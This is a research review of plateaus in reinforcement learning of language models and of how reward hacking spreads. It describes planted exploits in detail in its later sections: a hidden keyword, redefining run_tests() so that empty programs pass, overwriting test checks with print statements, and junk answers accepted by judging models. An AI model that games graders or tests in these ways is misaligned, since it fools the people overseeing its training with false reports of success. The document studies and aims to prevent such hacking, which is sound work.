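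They tested this on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots with different bodies, each of which had to reach a goal. PPO holds the new policy close to an older copy of itself, and they varied the average age of that copy. An older copy makes each policy update smaller. With an average age of 16 gradient steps, the success rate stalled early. When they loaded the stalled policy and raised the average age to 256, the success rate immediately began rising again and reached the same level as in a run that had used 256 from the start.

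They also ran the test in reverse. A policy trained at 256 fell back to the lower plateau when they changed the setting to 16. The stalled policy's network could therefore learn more, and its experience contained enough information to learn from. In a related test at an average age of 8, none of the five learning rates they tried for the small gradient steps made up for the poor setting.

The best step size also depended on the length of the run. Small steps left the policy undertrained in short runs, and large steps made it stall in long ones. Settings that look best in a short trial can therefore produce a plateau in a long run, as with response length in ScaleRL.

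Beukman and colleagues then applied the idea to Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the standard 2,048 copies of the environment running in parallel, performance stopped improving after less than ten billion interactions and later got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 GPUs, each update used far more experience, which reduced the noise and made the steps smaller. Performance then kept rising up to a trillion interactions. Some of the puzzles have no solution, so the researchers also estimated the best possible success rate, which is roughly the task ceiling.

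All of these tasks give frequent feedback about progress. Training a language model with one pass-or-fail grade at the end of a long response differs because the reward is sparse, and Beukman and colleagues leave sparse rewards to future work. They do note that larger batches also led to a higher asymptote in Khatri and colleagues' work.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to a language model that had stalled. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.69 on a set of math benchmarks after 3,000 training steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Over another 535 steps with the same settings, its score rose to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. When training was resumed from step 3,000 with 512 rollouts per problem, the score reached 62.62 in less time and 63.03 by the end of the run. Scores on code and logic puzzles also rose.

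Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration rather than a fundamental limit. The gain was small, at 1.34 points on math over the stalled model, and on some benchmarks neither setting brought consistent improvement. The cause is also less certain than they suggest. The new setting raised rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 but only cut problems per step from 512 to 128, so total rollouts per step rose from 8,192 to 65,536. Khatri and colleagues found that varying rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 made little difference when the total stayed the same. The larger total may therefore account for much of the gain, although neither team tested 512 rollouts per problem while holding the total constant.

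### Gains too slow to see

A run can also look as if it has stopped improving when its gains are only slowing down. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how slow the gains can be. For the model o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. Giving a trained model 100 times as much compute to answer with raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. At o1's rate, matching that second gain through training would take about 10,000 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

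A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute works out to 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Suppose a run improves at this rate and every step uses the same amount of compute. The score rises by about 5 points between steps 100 and 200, by 0.7 points between steps 1,000 and 1,100, and by 0.07 points between steps 10,000 and 10,100. One problem on a 30-problem AIME set is worth 3.3 points, so the later gains would be indistinguishable from noise. The curve looks like a plateau on a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, even though it is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

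Ord's figures come from one company's charts for one competition, and Ord presumes that the straight line is the middle of a larger S-curve. The sigmoid formula is also almost a straight line near *C*_mid when plotted against the natural logarithm of compute, with a slope of *B*(*A* − *R*₀)/4. Data from that part of the curve are compatible with either a nearby ceiling or no ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well researchers can tell these cases apart. They compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law,

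*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + *B*_lin log(*C*/*C*_ref),

in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount and the score never levels off. *C*_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on 48,000 math problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted both runs very well, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable.

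Cheng and colleagues then extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The math run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run with added coding problems leveled off and the law increasingly overestimated its scores. The quality of the earlier fits did not indicate which run would level off.

The fitted asymptotes were also much less stable than those of Khatri and colleagues. For one math benchmark, the fit put the asymptote at 1.0, the highest value the researchers allowed. For a coding benchmark, the second run's asymptote was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do not establish a long-run ceiling. An asymptote is not very reliable if it is fitted before a run has clearly begun to level off, and their runs were short, while the longest run of Khatri and colleagues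 lasted 7,400 steps. Cheng and colleagues also tested on outside benchmarks instead of problems held out from the training set.

A run that is still gaining slowly may be nearly as exposed to exploits as one that has saturated. In Geodesic's toy model, the exploit began to displace honest work once honest reward had flattened. A gain of 0.07 points in 100 steps is close to flat, and a policy at 66 percent has a third of the reward left to gain.

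### When nothing moves the plateau

These tests can rule out a task ceiling but can't confirm one. If honest reward doesn't rise after a change, the run may have reached the ceiling, or the team may not have tried the change that would have helped. The model may also be withholding effort, which would keep its reward below what it could earn.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that must sometimes abstain from acting, describes a plateau that persisted despite a much stronger learning signal. In the original run, about 15 of every 16 groups of rollouts had identical rewards within the group and so gave no learning signal. The researchers then made sampling more random, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 iterations instead of 150. Only about 3 in 16 groups then had identical rewards, and the usable signal grew five- to tenfold, but performance on held-out examples stayed in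 the same range. The missing signal probably didn't cause the plateau, though it is still unclear whether a different model or different data would have done better.

Researchers can find the task ceiling directly for a small arithmetic task. For *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford course project, Aarohi Gupta trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the number game described earlier, with three or four numbers per problem. The training method was RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. The trained model succeeded on 56.3 percent of its attempts at 50 test problems.

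Gupta tried four ways to raise this figure:

- starting with three-number problems and making sampling more random when the four-number ones arrived
- penalizing responses that gave no answer
- making sampling more random whenever such responses became common
- training the model to imitate its own correct solutions

One further test doubled the length limit for answers, and another had the model imitate only correct solutions that used multiplication or division. None of the six tests improved on 56.3 percent. Four made the result worse by 5 to 9 points, and the other two changed it by no more than the variation between baseline runs, which was about 5 points.

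After six failures in a row, Gupta checked whether the remaining problems were faulty. Eleven of the 50 had no correct answer in 320 attempts, 64 from each of five trained versions of the model. Gupta used a program to list every valid expression for each problem. All eleven had solutions, and every solution needed multiplication or division. The other 39 problems had each been solved at least once, so the task ceiling was 100 percent, and the plateau was far below it.

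The model's attempts show that it had trouble combining multiplication or division with other steps. One problem asks for 44 from the numbers 2, 4 and 26, and the answer is 2 × (26 − 4). In 89 readable attempts, the model never multiplied or divided, and it kept returning to 26 + 4 + 2 = 32. On a harder problem, it noticed that 78/39 is 2 but didn't combine this with the other steps it needed. Gupta suggests that a larger model, training data aimed at such combinations, or a search procedure at answer time might help, but did not test any of these. The changes Gupta did test each had only one run of 100 steps or fewer, so the project shows only that the plateau resisted these particular changes in one small model. Whether reinforcement learning can add such an ability at all is a separate dispute.

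Counting groups with identical rewards would not have identified this plateau. By the end of training, about 29 percent of groups had them, and in most of those every answer was correct. Few were groups in which every rollout failed, because the grader gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for no answer. A group with no correct answer could still have mixed rewards, and the update then taught the model to finish with some answer, right or wrong.

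This partial credit wouldn't protect the eleven unsolved problems from exploitation. If the model happened to produce an exploit worth 1 on one of them, the best competing response in the group would be a well-formatted wrong answer worth 0.1.

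## Studies of whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do

In the Countdown project, none of the changes taught the model to combine multiplication or division with other steps. Researchers disagree about whether any amount of reinforcement learning could have done so. One view is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it already produces occasionally. If so, the starting model limits how well a run can do, and a team on a capability-limited plateau will eventually need a stronger model or outside examples. The other view is that training can build new solutions, so the limit rises during training.

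### Counting the problems a model can reach

Both sides mostly rely on the same measurement. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. pass@256 comes close to counting the problems that the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has 100 problems of three kinds:

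| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 60 easier problems | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate on 20 hard problems | 2% | 2% |
| Success rate on 20 unsolved problems | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 24.4% | 48.4% |
| pass@256 | 79.9% | 79.9% |

Training has almost doubled pass@1 without enabling the model to solve any new problems. Many papers call this *sharpening*, and they call a rise in pass@*k* at large *k* *expansion*. Training can also lower pass@256. If it had cut the success rate on the 20 hard problems to 0.1 percent, pass@1 would still be 48.0 percent, but pass@256 would be only 64.5 percent.

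If training can only sharpen, pass@1 in this example can't exceed about 80 percent, however long the run. A plateau at 48 percent would be far below that limit.

### The case for a fixed limit

The best-known evidence for a fixed limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1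 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Math graders usually check only the final answer, so a weak model given hundreds of attempts might get some problems right by guessing. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a school math dataset, and for 5 of 6 in the harder AIME 2024 competition, excluding one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the effect.

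The claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model has weaker support. The starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's responses, but the researchers measured this for only two problems.

All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried stopped well short of the supposed limit, leaving pass@1 on held-out problems more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. So even if the starting model does set the limit, that limit doesn't explain why these runs leveled off where they did.

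When a model of the same size was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, its pass@*k* curve rose well above the starting model's at every *k*. A network of this size can therefore learn better solutions than it did through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

### A ceiling set by entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training stops early because the policy's entropy falls. Entropy is the policy's average uncertainty about the next piece of text, and it falls as training concentrates probability on responses that earned reward. At zero entropy the policy gives the same response to a prompt every time, so no group of responses has mixed rewards and learning stops.

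They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that one formula fitted every run:

*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*.

*R* is the score on test problems, *H* is the entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Setting *H* to zero gives a ceiling of −*a* + *b*. With invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the score is 0.16 at an entropy of 1, 0.48 at 0.1, and 0.50 at 0, so a policy with an entropy of 0.1 has already made nearly all the progress it will make.

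On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps produced 76 percent of the performance gain and used up 73 percent of the entropy. A formula fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve, which Cui and colleagues take to mean that the formula's constants depend on the model and the data.

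These results come from runs that do nothing to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues then limited updates on the tokens that reduced entropy fastest, which tend to be already likely tokens with a high advantage. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, the better of their two methods raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 and its AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 36.8. Changing the method raised the plateau, so the plateau under ordinary GRPO was capability-limited. Cui and colleagues also say that the ceiling is not intrinsic to reinforcement learning.

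*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that how closely the two move together depends heavily on the task. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) added an entropy-based term to the advantage and raised pass@*k* even at very large *k*. Lost entropy also doesn't fully explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. They made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the starting model's, but the trained model still did worse than the starting model at large *k*.

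### Longer training and more rollouts

The first prominent counterexample was ProRL, a 2025 method that runs reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a mix of tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL lastingly expanded what the model could do on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

BroRL increased the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, which made a stalled ProRL model improve again, but only slightly. For the same training time, its advantage over continued ProRL training was a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 individual results, which is small but statistically clear.

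Liu and colleagues also have a theory of why small groups of rollouts limit a model's improvement. An update raises the probability of correct choices that the policy sampled and lowers that of incorrect ones it sampled. The probabilities of unsampled choices change too, because all the probabilities must sum to one. If most of the sampled choices earned reward, the unsampled ones lose probability, including the correct ones. A solution that the policy produces 1 percent of the time is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16, but from only 0.6 percent of groups of 512. In their simulations, no correct choice lost probability when the groups were very large.

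This plausibly explains the narrowing at large *k*, since small groups miss rare solutions, and it suggests that the narrowing is a side effect of the sampling budget. When Yue and colleagues used 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, a much smaller change than going to 512, pass@*k* rose slightly but stayed below the starting model's at large *k*.

However, BroRL tested the revived model with pass@1. A higher pass@1 shows that the plateau wasn't final, but not whether the model can solve new problems or has only become more reliable at problems it could already solve.

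### Learning tasks that begin with no successes

A stronger test starts with tasks that the model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such tasks from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language to describe the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

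Ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no improvement, as expected when every attempt in a group fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Partial reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to pass-or-fail reward, starting from this partly trained model. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent, and the model went on to solve the whole family of test puzzles.

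After 400 steps, the pass-or-fail curve looked like a plateau. An exploit would also have been most dangerous during this flat stretch, because a rollout that used it would usually have been the only one in its group to earn a reward.

The result is hard to reconcile with a limit fixed by what the starting model produces in 128 attempts, but it doesn't prove that the starting model's success rate was exactly zero. The model also didn't learn from pass-or-fail reward alone. It received partial credit for failed programs that were closer to working, and someone had to design that signal.

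The same recipe failed on a harder puzzle family, where complete solutions never appeared. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on which puzzles were used. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Training on puzzles about matching color patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, which is also about finding patterns, but training on puzzles that treat colors as binary digits did not.

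### What studies in 2026 found

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported both sharpening and expansion in the same models. After training Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on math, they most often saw pass@1 rise and pass@1024 fall, especially on math benchmarks, as Yue and colleagues had. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the starting Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@*k* at large *k* on a programming benchmark.

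They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 responses per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 responses to that question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy the starting model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from a set of 16 responses 44 percent of the time.

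Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@*k* can rise or fall even when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, so a rise at large *k* doesn't prove that the model learned something new. The measure is most sensitive to problems with a success rate near 1/*k*. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10 to 64 percent, while pass@1 barely changes.

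In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to the right single symbol. On the harder problems, solutions that applied one rule at a time exceeded the 256-token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest, given 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

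It did so by merging several rules into one step. For example, when one rule turned *ae* into *c* and another turned *bc* into *a*, the model learned to turn *bae* straight into *a*. These merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the effect. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

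The grader in the symbol task checked only the format and the final symbol, so made-up steps that happened to end on the right symbol also earned reward, but such steps stayed rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO favors a type of step according to how much more common it is in successful rollouts than in failed ones for the same problem. A made-up step often leads to the wrong symbol, which limits how much GRPO favors it. An exploit that always works would not be limited in this way.

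Several other studies from 2026 report expansion, though not all of them test it well:

- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models failed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, and about 38 others dropped out of reach. The method includes imitation of a stronger model's solutions to a few problems near the limit, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't get the credit. Some starting scores were also very low, which leaves easy room for improvement.
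- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when reinforcement learning followed imitation of worked solutions, and expansion when it came directly after partial pretraining. The paper's suggested reason is that imitation had already shown the model solutions to the same questions.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. On one of three task categories, the trained agent was slightly worse with a single attempt, at 33.5 against 36.3 percent, but 4 points better with 64.
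- *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent that did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. Sharpening could produce the same result. Raising a success rate from 5 to 40 percent would take the agent from 56 percent in sixteen attempts to 64 percent in two, without any new ability.

The evidence for sharpening is uneven too. *What Broke & Why* calls its test of Qwen3-14B decisive because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, but the test had 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) makes a better case for factual questions. On three question sets, trained models had a clear lead at up to 64 attempts, and the lead shrank toward 256. Training seems to have made stored facts easier to recall, as one would expect, since a model can't work out an obscure fact by combining skills.

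*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tries to reconcile these results by asking what the starting model lacks. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, the plateau is *composition-limited*. If it lacks a skill, the plateau is *acquisition-limited*, and the model probably needs another kind of training first. The multiplication failures in Countdown look composition-limited, while plateaus caused by missing facts are acquisition-limited.

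In experiments with three small models, Qu found that reinforcement learning did not improve models that performed each step reliably but never sampled a complete solution. A few worked examples of how to combine the steps were enough to make the models succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes a similar pattern in command-line agents. Training mostly kept their existing low-level skills and changed when they used them.

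### How task difficulty, training length and *k* change the answer

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could do at the start, but ordinary training on familiar math mostly sharpens existing abilities. Tests on newer models such as Qwen3-14B still support this second finding. New abilities tend to appear on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds but has the necessary component skills, and they often require a long run or some outside help. The entropy formula is less well established than these findings because it applies only to runs without entropy control.

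None of these studies compares a leading company's model before and after reinforcement learning. Most use models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so their numbers may not apply to frontier models. The problem of never sampling a success still applies to stronger models, but on harder tasks.

The most useful *k* for predicting whether a run will get past a plateau is the number of attempts the run makes at each problem. A run that visits each problem 100 times with 16 rollouts makes 1,600 attempts at it. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt then has an 80 percent chance of turning up at least once, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 1.6 percent chance. Both might count as within the starting model's reach at a large enough *k*, but the run will probably find only the first. Practice on other problems can improve these odds, as it did in the symbol task, where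 merged steps spread from one problem to another.

An exploit that works on every problem has far more chances to appear than a solution to a single problem. If the run covers 1,000 problems, it makes 1.6 million attempts, and an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per attempt will appear about 16 times. On a plateau where each remaining problem needs its own rare solution, the policy may sample a general exploit well before it samples most of the honest solutions.

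## Experiments with a planted shortcut and tasks of different difficulty

In theory, a faulty grader should do more damage on a capability-limited plateau than elsewhere. Researchers can test this by planting an exploit, so that they know what to look for, and then making the task easier or harder to solve honestly.

### A secret keyword

Prime Intellect ran the most direct test in May 2026, in the same study as its experiments with rare words. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts, for example about the benefits of exercise. The prompt listed up to nine rules, such as using exactly five sentences, no commas and the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked the rules and computed a visible reward *V*. A hidden reward *H* was 1 if the text contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned, and 0 otherwise. Training used a weighted sum of the two:

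*R* = (1 − *w*)*V* + *wH*.

The company then changed which rules counted and how their scores were combined. It recorded how many steps the hidden reward took to reach 50 percent.

| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
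| All rules, averaged | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven rules, averaged | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the policy and slowest when the policy could still improve at it. But it also spread quickly when the policy had already solved the task, even though the earlier arithmetic implies that an exploit gains nothing on a solved task.

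The hidden reward was added to the visible one. Suppose its weight, *w*, is 0.2. A text that follows every rule then scores 0.8 without the keyword and 1.0 with it. The task ceiling is 0.8 and the grader maximum is 1.0, so however good the policy gets, it can earn the last 0.2 only through exploitation. Overwriting a test suite, by contrast, earns only the same reward as writing a correct program. A judging model that gives extra credit for long or flattering answers would behave more like the keyword.

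A flat visible reward also makes the hidden reward the only source of differences in advantage between texts. If 16 texts all have the same visible reward and one contains "silver", that text gets the full advantage of a lone exploit, 3.87, whatever the value of *w*. If the visible rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and *w* is still 0.2, the word adds only about 2.0 to the advantage. Prime Intellect explains this more generally as the two rewards competing for a limited learning signal.

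One of its runs suggests that a rule meant to discourage a shortcut can encourage it. The company added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but "silver" spread more readily than before. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible reward harder to raise.

Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of system prompts, a run with no system prompt took 64 steps. If that run used the averaged task with all the rules, as seems likely, two runs of the same setup differed by 6 steps, so the 7-step gap between 51 and 58 is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 38 and 77 is less likely to be due to chance. Factors other than difficulty also mattered, since a system prompt that told the model not to write about metals brought hacking forward from step 64 to step 41.

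Adding a keyword is so easy that we can't infer from this experiment whether a model too weak for its task would find an exploit that takes some skill. The experiment also used only one small model and runs of 100 steps, so it provides little evidence about how long a larger model would go without using the exploit on a task where it was still improving.

### Hard and easy problems

Exploits that replace honest work allow a better comparison. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, with another language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept an answer that is only a single brace or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the model solved each problem in the hard set once or twice in eight attempts (16.6 percent on average) and each problem in the easy set five to seven times (76.1 percent).

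Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard set and not on the easy one. In the other five, no exploit took hold on either. (The researchers counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of test responses rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two tests in a row.)

On hard problems an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones, as expected from the example of a lone exploit among sixteen rollouts. A simpler reason for the difference is also that these exploits didn't always work. One judge accepted the single brace on 63 percent of problems, while the policy solved 16.6 percent of the hard problems and 76.1 percent of the easy ones. Switching to the brace would therefore have raised reward on the hard set but lowered it on the easy set.

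Hard problems alone did not produce exploitation, however. The original model used one of the 14 known exploits in 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs that started without extra exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To get exploitation, Lyu and colleagues first had to mix the exploits into the fine-tuning data.

The researchers could predict which exploit would spread first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. This product is the rate at which the exploit earned reward at the start. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the exploit with the highest product spread first. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only 6. In some runs, an exploit with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the early leader. The "cheapest path" early in a run was therefore the exploit that earned reward most often,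 and later it was sometimes the one with the highest reward per attempt.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with an exploit that worked on every problem. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. If the response defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, so an empty function let any program pass and earn the same reward as a correct solution.

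The researchers made sets of 992 problems at different levels of difficulty. The starting model solved 20 percent of the hard set and 49 percent of the easy set. Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rates, so easier problems seem to have made hacking less likely as well as delaying it.

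The difference in the number of hacking runs is suggestive but not conclusive. If difficulty had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large in about 9 percent of such comparisons. Wong and colleagues also count a run as hacking only when exploits outnumber correct responses, which slightly favors the easy set because a policy that solves more problems needs more exploits to be counted.

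Easy and hard problems can differ in ways other than difficulty, so Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, kept the problems the same and varied the limit on how many honest, correct rollouts could contribute to each update. They gave two small models write access to the tests for LeetCode problems. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking became dominant sooner in both models. This is the best evidence here that a shortage of honest reward itself encourages exploitation, because the problems, the exploit and the models' starting skill all stayed the same. The limit must also have slowed honest learning, so its effect may have grown over the run.

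When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini, a model with 4 billion parameters, kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still switched to hacking. Whether a model switches to hacking depends on how hard the problems are for that model.

### Does exploitation wait for a plateau?

The exploit was available from the first step in all of these experiments. They therefore test the effect of scarce honest reward, which is not quite the same as that of a long plateau.

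Both of Wu and Tang's models started rewriting the tests almost immediately, but their new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. Fifteen steps are too few to tell whether honest reward had stopped rising. In Wong and colleagues' hard-set runs, the policy solved 20 percent of problems on average at the start and about 35 percent when hacking broke out, so honest training was still working or had been until recently.

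A run in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* comes closer to the sequence the theory predicts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on contest problems, with an incomplete set of tests that the model could fool in three ways. The share of programs that passed the full tests, which the model never saw, peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and later fell to 12 percent. Outright hacks didn't reach a quarter of rollouts until about step 164.

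Honest success thus stopped rising about 60 steps before hacking became common, but it did not hold steady in between. Over those steps, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones became more frequent. The policy may already have been adapting to the weaknesses of the tests, in which case the peak was an early effect of the faulty grader rather than the cause of the later hacking.

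A plateau makes exploitation more attractive relative to honest work, but exploitation can also spread without one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small test environments, including one where the model could alter its own score and one where it graded its own answers. Models often learned the exploit while their ordinary performance scores stayed level or improved.

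### The order of the tasks

Since the same problems can be hard early in a run and easy later, their order might matter as much as their average difficulty. *SimHack*, a study from Google Research and the University of Illinois, examines this using records of 325 runs on LeetCode problems. Most of the runs use the run_tests() exploit. In the others, the policy could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt.

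The study's main product is a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or neither. It estimates how a reward for a response to one problem changes the probabilities for all the others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the researchers used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion. They define onset as the point when hacks make up half of all rollouts. The simulator's predictions of the median onset for eight training setups were off by 11.3 percent on average.

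Many teams train on easy problems before harder ones. In real runs, this order led to hacking earlier than many alternatives did. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happens because the hard problems are grouped late in training, where correct rollouts are rarer and compete less with any exploit the policy has found.

They also designed other orderings by hand, picked four that looked promising in the simulator, and tested them in real training. On average, the policy trained 96.6 percent longer than with four standard orderings before hacking dominated, and its accuracy before that point was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Order therefore matters a great deal, but these runs don't isolate the reason, because an ordering changes both which exploits the policy samples early and how many correct answers compete with them.

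*SimHack* counts a response with a correct program as a hack if it also replaces the tests with much weaker ones. Half of all rollouts can therefore be hacks while the policy still solves many of the problems.

This result is consistent with the finding that easier problem sets reduce hacking. An easy set provides honest successes throughout the run. An easy-first order can provide as many in total as a random order, but most of them come early, so fewer are left when the hard problems arrive.

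Dropping problems once the policy almost always solves them, a common way to save compute that ScaleRL also uses, may have a similar effect. Suppose a policy always solves 60 of 100 problems, never solves the other 40, and produces an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts. If each step uses 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, about six of the problems are unsolved, and the policy has a 10 percent chance per step of sampling the exploit on at least one of them. After the trainer drops the 60 solved problems, all 16 problems in each step are unsolved, and the chance rises to 23 percent.

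Dropping problems that the policy always solves does not directly weaken honest work, because they give no learning signal. Problems that it solves 95 percent of the time still give some. Whenever one rollout fails, the update favors the honest ones, which may help keep the policy honest on other problems, so dropping these problems could make hacking more likely. None of these experiments tested this with an exploit present, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured. The nearest evidence is the limit on correct rollouts, which also removed honest successes from the updates and made hacking start earlier.

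*SimHack* also found that more rollouts per problem led to earlier hacking, probably because the policy had more chances to sample a rare exploit. More rollouts can also help a stalled policy improve again, as in BroRL. Adding them can therefore both raise a capability-limited plateau and speed up the discovery of exploits, so a team has reason to check the grader first.

### When exploits hardly spread

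Models do not always come to rely on planted exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from inserting a particular comment to changing the inputs from which the grader computes the right answers. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could work out the exploit.

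The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, measured hacking rose about five times more slowly than reward, and many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts to solve the task, with bugs that the tests missed.

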